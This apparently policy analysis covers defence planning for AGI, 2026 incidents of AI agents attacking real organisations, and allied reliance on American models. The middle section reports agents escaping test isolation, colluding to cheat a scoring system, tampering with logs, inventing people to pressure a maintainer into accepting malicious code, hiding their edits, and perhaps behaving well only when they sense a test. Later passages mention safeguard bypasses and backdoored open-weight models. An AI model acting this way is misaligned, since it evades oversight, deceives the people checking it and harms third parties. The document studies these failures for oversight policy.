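| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 |

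The panel's milestone is the hardest to reach in practice, because a single exception would delay it. AI that outperformed nearly all accountants, programmers and analysts but not diplomats might meet Negele and colleagues' definition and still fail the panel's. The two forecasts therefore conflict less than their dates suggest.

The panel's answers give NATO's scientists some support, since both medians fall just after 2045, the last year covered by the scientists' latest report, and are consistent with the 2020 judgement. But if a typical panel member thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by about 2047, a substantial part of that probability falls within NATO's 20 years. Allowing for the assumption that the milestone comes this century lowers the figure somewhat, but not enough to make the possibility negligible.

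The panel also answered before the most striking results of 2026. By December of that year, AI had proved long-open mathematical conjectures and solved the Zero Energy hacking test. NATO's scientists had worried in 2020 about a plateau, but none came in the next six years. The 2023 warning of an AI winter covers 2028 to 2033, so it could still come true, although progress has sped up since 2023.

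These results may be weaker evidence about AGI than they seem. A computer can quickly check a proof or test whether an exploit works, but nobody can check a diplomat's advice that quickly. AI could therefore keep making rapid progress in mathematics and hacking while the panel's milestone remains decades away.

### Why planners might leave AGI at the margins

A defence plan that depended on the date of AGI would run into disputes about whether AGI had arrived, because nobody has defined it. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "next year" (quoted in Negele et al., RAND Europe, 2025). People still disagree about whether that happened in 2026, since AI reasons better than almost anyone about some mathematics but makes elementary mistakes elsewhere.

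A 2023 UK government paper on frontier AI acknowledged the debate over whether and when AGI might arrive, but argued that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it. On this view, planners should ask whether AI can find a submarine or hack into a power company, because the answers affect what to buy whether or not the system counts as AGI. NATO's scientists made a similar assumption in 2020. They thought AGI was unlikely, but repeated a claim that AI could have a strategic impact comparable to that of nuclear weapons.

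There have also been many false alarms about general AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. An army that planned around his prediction might have stopped training staff officers it still needed in 1985. Armed forces have limited money, so the more they spend on preparing for AGI, the less they have for other needs such as ammunition.

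Even if planners knew when AGI would arrive, they would not know when armed forces could use it. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* argues that public trust and civilian law, including European data protection rules, affect where allied forces can deploy AI. Human-level AI might therefore spread slowly through armed forces.

### Why they might plan for it anyway

Military equipment takes a long time to buy and stays in use even longer. Large British projects take six and a half years on average, so one approved in December 2026 would deliver in the middle of 2033, within the period when Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive. Britain, Japan and Italy plan to bring a new fighter into service in 2035 and will probably fly it for decades, so by the time AGI is certain, it will be too late for these countries to change what they have bought.

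The lack of a definition is also a manageable problem, because planners can describe what the AI does instead of naming it. Suppose a ministry can afford either a permanent headquarters for 800 planning staff or a large stock of artillery shells. If AI can do most staff work by 2035, much of the headquarters will stand empty, but the shells will be as useful as before. If AI falls short, both will be useful. The ministry can therefore see that the headquarters is the riskier purchase without knowing how capable AI will become, and it could reduce the risk by renting part of the building or constructing it in stages.

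NATO's scientists have twice warned of an AI winter that has not yet come. A planner who distrusts every prediction of AGI because earlier ones, such as Simon's, overestimated progress should also distrust predictions of a slowdown.

Governments also prepare for unlikely events when the stakes are high. They stockpile vaccines and practise for nuclear accidents, even though they don't think a pandemic or a meltdown is likely in a given year. If an adversary had AI that could do the work of its best analysts, engineers and hackers at little cost, it could gain an advantage that no single new weapon would give it. Even a 10% chance of that within 20 years would justify some preparation.

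The case for leaving AGI out is strong for plans that depend on a particular arrival date, but much weaker for using AGI scenarios to test existing plans. A war game costs very little compared with a fighter programme, and NATO already has the card it needs to start a game. Allied planners should include AGI as one possible future, but avoid buying anything that only makes sense if AGI arrives by a particular date.

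### What would settle the argument

The crowd predictions that SCSP used put weak AGI in 2027, so forecasters can check by the end of that year whether it has arrived. More likely, they will still disagree about the definition, which would strengthen the case for planning around particular capabilities instead. If the Forecasting Research Institute repeats its poll and the medians move from around 2050 into the 2030s, the medians would put AGI within the service life of nearly everything that armed forces are buying. If the medians stay around 2050 after the results of autumn 2026, sceptics will have a good argument that mathematics and hacking are special cases.

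The abilities that AI still lacks are a better guide than predicted dates. In 2023 the UK government said AI agents would need better accuracy, reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction before they could do more than basic tasks without supervision. Three years later, agents meet some of these requirements, at least in software work. A defence ministry could test the rest by giving an agent a month of staff work during an exercise, such as planning a brigade's supplies while road conditions and enemy actions keep changing. The main thing to check would be whether the agent noticed its own mistakes before the supplies ran out.

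Planners can already test the claim that AGI makes no difference to their decisions. They could rank their 20 largest programmes by military value under ordinary assumptions about AI, then again assuming that by 2035 both sides have AI that can do any desk job well. If the two rankings are nearly the same, leaving AGI out of defence plans would do very little harm. If several expensive programmes fall to the bottom of the second list, ministers should know that before they sign the contracts.

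## Is loss of control a security threat? The incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations without being told to. Some people treat this as a fault for developers to fix, while others treat it as a matter of national security, and Britain has moved a long way towards the second view. None of the incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still shut the agents down. But one government did not hear for about three months that an agent had entered its systems, which is a good reason not to leave the matter to developers alone.

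### Three incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in environments it believed were isolated. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, stressed that no human had directed the intrusion and that the models did it "just to cheat on a cybersecurity test".

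Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. METR's full report, from August 2026, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked rather than stealing the answers. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

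In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The third incident happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions, in 10 of the runs, against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When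 someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When people found out | What they called it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7–13 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day | "Warning shot" (OpenAI) |
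| Medicare | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | "Completely unacceptable" (the prime minister) |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI's security team noticed on 28 July and ended all runs within an hour | "Security incident" (AISI) |

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, no similar case was publicly known, but the Medicare breach had already happened. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, and Constantin reports that the company told British MPs more might come to light.

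### Whether anyone lost control

None of the three incidents meets Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no evident way to regain control. AISI ended its test quickly, and the agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's other systems. OpenAI also halted its hacking tests when it discovered the problem.

The Cabinet Office describes loss of control more broadly, as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The Hugging Face agents evaded oversight for a while, so they would probably fit this description. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the term means, and two officials could accept the same facts but disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

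Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for active loss of control are more informative than either definition. The incidents provide the most evidence on the second condition, a tendency to work against oversight, since agents tried to alter logs and disguise what they had done. The third condition is access, and AISI had given its agents the internet connection they misused. The evidence on the first condition, the capability to defeat oversight, is mixed, because OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation but could not prevent the company from detecting and stopping them. In January the House of Lords Library had reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. That conclusion now needs qualifying, at least for control over a test.

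### Britain treats it as security

On 12 October, the British government announced measures to address loss of control alongside cyber security. The Cabinet Office promised to explore extending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to cover the risk of losing control of AI. Officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses. A near miss might be an AI agent that tries to enter a hospital's network but fails because the password has changed. Reporting the attempt would alert the developer and other hospitals, even though no patient was harmed.

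A third measure was to plan for incidents involving AI agents, which the NCSC is also working on. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack like the Australian breach. He therefore treated an agent's unplanned intrusion as the same kind of event as an attack by a person. The next day MI5 announced its AI Threat Assessment Centre, so within two days ministers and an intelligence service had both treated the subject as a matter of national security.

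Most of the October measures were promises to examine something. The bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but they can report only what they have noticed. When a developer is the first to learn that its agent has entered a hospital's network, a reporting duty helps only if it also applies to the developer. The bill might not apply to a government portal like Australia's. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises only an amendment committing ministers to review whether the bill should cover government services.

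In July 2025, before the incidents, a government-commissioned study by the research organisation RAND recommended a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it and possibly mandatory reporting, according to the House of Lords Library. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a parliamentarian asked ministers whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including no mandatory incident reporting, no legal right to examine models and no power to stop a dangerous system.

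### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November, AISI sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who asked it to publish the text the next day. AISI's directors signed the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages to a committee of senior MPs. In one, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

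Their main judgement, in the second passage, was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing significant harm, though they said they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

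Behind the concern about speed are figures that Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, which means it would nearly triple in a year. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, which means more than a fivefold increase in a year, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster. These figures measure hacking skill and don't show how often models misuse it.

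The letter counts as an assessment of loss of control on the four-step scale, because the directors explained how it could happen and the basis for their concern. But they gave no probability, as "could" has no range on the British yardstick. The phrase "highly uncertain" suggests low confidence.

Burnham was less cautious. He told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed these words to the letter, but the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that they were Burnham's own. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and proposed four principles:

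- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly by working inside their laboratories.
- AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

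Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. This was his most concrete evidence of harm, but a rise in attacks by people using AI doesn't show that AI systems are escaping control. The rise is a good reason to spend more on cyber defence, and the Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had added £500 million for that and for testing frontier models. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He hopes to turn his principles into an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

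### Australia, NATO and the rest of Europe

Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI's conduct, complaining that the company had taken far too long to reveal the Medicare breach. By November, Information Age was describing the government's plans as an AI "crackdown". While the prime minister's complaint was about the company, Narayan presented the breach as the kind of attack Britain should prepare for. Australia has an agreement with the UK government for the two countries' AI institutes to work together on security risks, which would be a natural channel for sharing incident reports.

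In continental Europe, the most prominent response came from political leaders. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) on 21 September, they cited capable AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and warned of serious risks to safety and security. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that they wanted countries to share incident reports and that Norway was among the supporters. In November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) referred to a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe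 and secure.

Norway's political leaders have therefore gone further than PST did in its February assessment, which left out loss of control. PST wrote that assessment before the incidents, so its next one will better show whether the service now considers the subject part of its work.

NATO's governability principle already covers the kind of behaviour seen in the 2026 incidents. The incidents did not stop the alliance from using OpenAI's models for cyber defence, and the concern Rutte raised publicly in December was about encryption.

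### Why it may be a fault for developers to fix

The known incidents did little damage, and fairly ordinary precautions limited it. In the AI Security Institute (AISI) incident, a maintainer read the malicious code and rejected it, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure environment. AISI staff concluded that standard cyber security remained the most effective response. Software projects that already check contributions from strangers do not need intelligence warnings that a contributor might be an AI agent.

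The tests were also unusual. AISI's staff had made a mistake in some of the instructions that led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. Anthropic found four other incidents in which its Claude models acted on the real internet. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it, so its use of the internet was not an act of defiance. Anthropic then scanned its records for similar cases, including 9.2 million transcripts that it checked more closely, and found none as serious.

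Differences between models suggest that training matters too. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI (about 21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3%). The comparison is rough because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often when researchers replayed the scenario. If better training reduces the behaviour, the models' developers are best placed to fix it, because MI5 cannot train the models for them.

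Treating the problem as a national security issue could also make it harder to fix. AISI published its own mistakes so that other testers could avoid them. An intelligence service would probably have kept much of this information secret.

### Why it may be a national security matter

A government has to protect a hospital from a break-in whether the intruder is a spy or a badly supervised AI agent. It may not know at first which one it faces, and Metreweli's proposed hotlines could help clear up such confusion.

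The best evidence on this side is how long the incidents took to discover. An AI company's agents took part in a break-in lasting several days, and the company realised this only about a week after it ended. AISI looks for dangerous behaviour in AI, yet it took three days to notice what had happened in a test. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and general security monitoring raised the alarm. AISI admitted that it had not reviewed its internet access policy quickly enough as models improved. Agents in two of the incidents also tried to hide what they had done, and if other agents hid their actions successfully, those cases would still be unknown.

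The explanation that the models thought they were playing a game is also weaker than it first seemed. When AISI replayed its scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model did not attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models behaved better, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave better only when they suspect a test.

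The next incident may not be as harmless. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable model might write malicious code that a careful maintainer would approve.

Responsibility for AI incidents should be divided as it is at a nuclear power station, where the operator repairs a faulty valve but must report a serious failure to the authorities, who have plans for evacuating the neighbours. The evidence supports a duty on developers to report quickly and a government plan for stopping an agent that is attacking essential services. It does not support describing today's agents as an enemy, because they broke into systems to do well on tests. McCallum's image of an actor that can out-think people also fits them poorly, since human reviewers and security staff stopped them.

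### What would settle the matter

The most useful missing figure is how often such behaviour happens in normal use. A list of 19 incidents can't show this without the number of tasks that agents completed in the same period, so near-miss reports should include that number and whether the safeguards were on. The case for treating the incidents as product faults would be much stronger if a year of compulsory reports showed that nearly all of them came from tests with safeguards off. A few serious cases among ordinary customers would weaken it.

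Investigators also need to know why the agents did it. METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Its work on Hugging Face shows how limited such access still is. According to beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact their report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

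AISI could repeat its experiment with a solvable task, the usual safeguards on and no sign that it is a test. If the attacks stopped, the unusual conditions of the original experiment probably caused them. Companies could measure how fast they discover incidents by making a few agents misbehave, without warning the staff who monitor them, and recording how long those staff take to notice.

The strongest evidence that loss of control is a security threat would be an agent that kept operating after its owners tried to stop it. No agent is known to have done so in 2026. One confirmed case outside a laboratory would matter more than any number of break-ins that ended when someone switched the system off.

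## Can allies rely on American models?

Allied governments get most of their frontier AI from American companies, and in June 2026 Washington showed that it could cut off access to the newest models within hours. Access has widened since, but no public agreement guarantees it. Allies can therefore rely on American models for work that can wait or move to another model, but not for work that must continue during a dispute with Washington.

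### What a cut-off would stop

Suppose a Norwegian military cyber team uses an American model to look for flaws in its software. The team depends on the United States in five ways:

| Layer | What the team depends on | What a cut-off would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan | New data centres and replacements; installed chips keep working |
| Cloud | Servers that an American company runs | The model and anything else on those servers, within hours |
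| Model weights | The numbers that make the model work, which the company usually keeps | All use, unless the team has its own copy |
| Updates | New versions and fixes | Improvement; an existing copy keeps working but falls behind |
| Permission | The company's consent and, if Washington requires one, an export licence | Lawful use by whomever the order names, even if the technology still works |

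A ban on chip sales would take the longest to hurt allies. They have some reason to worry about one, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped sales of advanced chips to several NATO members, including Poland and the Baltic states. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, according to Harvard Law Review. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed a stricter worldwide licensing system among the possible replacements.

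A cloud cut-off would take effect much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic typically host their frontier models on servers in the United States, which customers reach remotely, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Microsoft has promised Europeans it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services. A lawsuit would help the Norwegian team only if a judge acted quickly.

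A copy of the weights on Norwegian servers would still work after a cut-off, but it would fall behind newer models. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, so within about half a year anyone could download one as good as that copy.

### From limited release to the June order

Anthropic was the first to decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview, its model with exceptional hacking ability. In April it gave about 50 organisations access. Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model, but in May no EU government or company seemed to have access, according to Tech Brew's *GPT for thee, Mythos for me*.

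EU institutions pressed for access with little success. Cyber Daily reported that the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* adds that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU would make sure it got access "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. Those powers let the office evaluate a model as a regulator, but the EU also wanted to use Mythos to protect its own networks.

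Anthropic relented in early June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get Mythos. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. None of the 14 was on NATO's eastern flank, though the list was incomplete. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the newspaper also named NATO as a partner, but Anthropic did not confirm this.

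On the same day, 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models up to 30 days before release, according to War on the Rocks. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the framework covers, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains. Section 3(c) says nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this clause the most important in the text.

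### The cut-off

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to approved defenders. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either version, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. British officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, but Anthropic mentioned no exception for them.

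HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. It was then 11:21 p.m. in Brussels, so a European team would have had until 12:51 a.m. to move its work elsewhere. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its older models kept working, and probably few organisations had come to depend on a model that was three days old.

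*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the preview version of Mythos, but ENISA lost access. An ally's access could therefore depend on who it is and which version it has.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the partner as Amazon and says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is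 right, Washington cut its allies off from an ability they could have got from China.

The legal argument matters more to allies than this flaw. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The June order treated remote use of a model as needing a licence, an approach that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. On this reading, the Norwegian team could need American permission even if it never downloaded anything. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

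Washington restored access in stages. On 26 June it let a group of American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Anthropic describes a narrower change, a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

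### The Ankara summit

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable returned. Stanciuc, citing Politico, wrote that Trump arrived with unusual leverage because the United States decides which allies get the most advanced AI. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that every capability available to adversaries was also available to allies if they moved first. But the events of June had shown that allies also needed Washington's permission.

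The summit did not settle whether allies can rely on American models, because the declaration's line on adopting powerful AI models set no terms of access. Leaders announced more on conventional weapons. At an industry forum on 7 July, NATO announced tens of billions in new purchases, including a drone initiative (FPRI, *Experts React*, 2026). Trump also said he would license Ukraine to manufacture the American Patriot air defence system (ICDS, 2026). Governments have long experience of licensing missile production, but no equivalent for a model that a company runs on its own servers and replaces every few months.

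On the second day of allied leaders' summit with Trump in Ankara, Axios reported that his administration had cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for broad release. OpenAI had limited the model to selected partners since 26 June at the government's request. Customers in allied countries had been waiting for a decision that their leaders had no part in.

### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this sequence amounted to licensing in practice, whatever the June order said. The think tank opposes much of Trump's agenda, but the delay to GPT-5.6 supports its argument. OpenAI had planned an open launch. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, it agreed to a limited one and waited for the government's approval. "Licensing" fits less well in one respect, because a licensing system normally has published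 rules on what applicants must do.

The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* asked which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

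For allies, the most important question is whether the framework allows early sharing of models with foreign governments. If it doesn't, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access that much of its work depends on. British officials would then not learn what a model can do until their adversaries might already be using it.

### Access at the end of 2026

Allies have far more access than they had in May. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI had given its cyber security models to NATO's core institutions, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. ENISA used them to find four vulnerabilities in software that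 EU institutions run, and all now have fixes.

Having two suppliers protects ENISA if one of them changes its mind. It gives no protection against an American order that covers both.

### Staying close to Washington

Allies could accept their dependence and negotiate better terms. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, focuses on guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. It does not cover military AI, where losing access could do the most harm.

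This is the cheapest option, since allies would pay mainly for what they use, but it could be more difficult politically. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals, while Washington was still restricting their access to models. Regnier said EU laws were "not up for negotiation" in the planned technology talks. The delay is hard to predict, but ENISA needed months to get one model, and a binding agreement among governments would probably take longer.

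The main weakness is that Washington could break its promise when an ally most needed the model. A useful agreement would list the permitted reasons for a cut-off, require several months' notice and let allies keep running a copy in their own data centres. The Trump administration has already demanded similar protection for itself in its June memorandum, which forbids companies from disabling AI that American forces depend on. Europe also has bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

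### Building European models

ICDS argues in its November brief that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without relying on the United States, especially advanced models that coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. It wants them to build a complete European AI industry and acknowledges that their armed forces have adopted AI unevenly.

France has gone furthest in this direction. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the French company Mistral that lets the forces use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. RUSI reports that in Britain, BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other companies announced in June that they would help design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

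Building an alternative to American models would be very expensive. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for a few giant data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which did not include the cost of developing a model. Building the alternative would probably take years, during which American companies would also keep improving. The data centres would still need American-designed chips, so Washington could slow the project even if it could not switch off the finished model.

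A European model can still be useful without being the best in the world. The standard for translating intercepted radio messages is fairly fixed, so once a model meets it, a better one adds little. In cyber defence, however, defenders have to keep up with attackers, and a team that checks its software with last year's model may miss flaws that an attacker finds with this year's. European models will therefore be good enough for translation, logistics and summarising reports long before they are good enough for finding software flaws.

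### Running open-weight models

The quickest way for an ally to reduce its dependence on a supplier is to download an open-weight model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This helps the ally because the supplier cannot cut off its access.

A team could start testing such a model the same day. It would pay for servers and specialists but usually not a licence fee, and the model would be some months behind the frontier. Many users already choose such models. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national programme builds on it. War on the Rocks argues that every unpredictable American pause pushes more governments towards Chinese suppliers.

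The main weakness of open-weight models is that the strongest ones are Chinese. Estonian intelligence has found censorship in DeepSeek's answers, and a developer could train a model to write unsafe code when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which ordinary tests might miss. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, warns of a slower danger, in which China gives the models away and sells the technology around them, much as Huawei did with telephone networks. An ally could avoid relying on that technology by running the models on its own servers, but it would still depend on Chinese companies to publish the next model. Allies could avoid Chinese models by using the ones whose weights Mistral publishes, though these are of somewhat lower quality.

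The most sensible approach for allies is to use American models where frontier capability matters and keep a tested European or open-weight model in reserve for essential tasks. The reserve would be worse than the American model, but much better than having no model at all.

### What would settle the matter

A published agreement that set a notice period and limited the grounds for cutting off access would greatly strengthen the case for relying on Washington. If the court hearing the lawsuit over the June order rules that remote use is not an export, the Commerce Department would need another way to cut allies off. Congress could provide one by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House of Representatives approved the bill in January.

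Another cut-off would be the most direct test of whether close ties protect allies' access to American models. If NATO and ENISA kept their access while other foreign users lost theirs, that would show the value of those ties. There would be a very strong case for paying for European models if NATO and ENISA lost access too.

Supporters of European models could make their case by showing that the models meet a defined military need. NATO's communications agency could plant 100 flaws in a copy of one of its networks and test how many American, European and open-weight models can find when run on servers in Europe. A European model that found nearly as many as the best American one would be ready for real work, whatever its rank on general benchmarks.

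Defence ministries can measure their dependence on American models now. They could turn off all of these models for a week during an exercise, without warning staff, and record which tasks stopped and how long replacements took to start.
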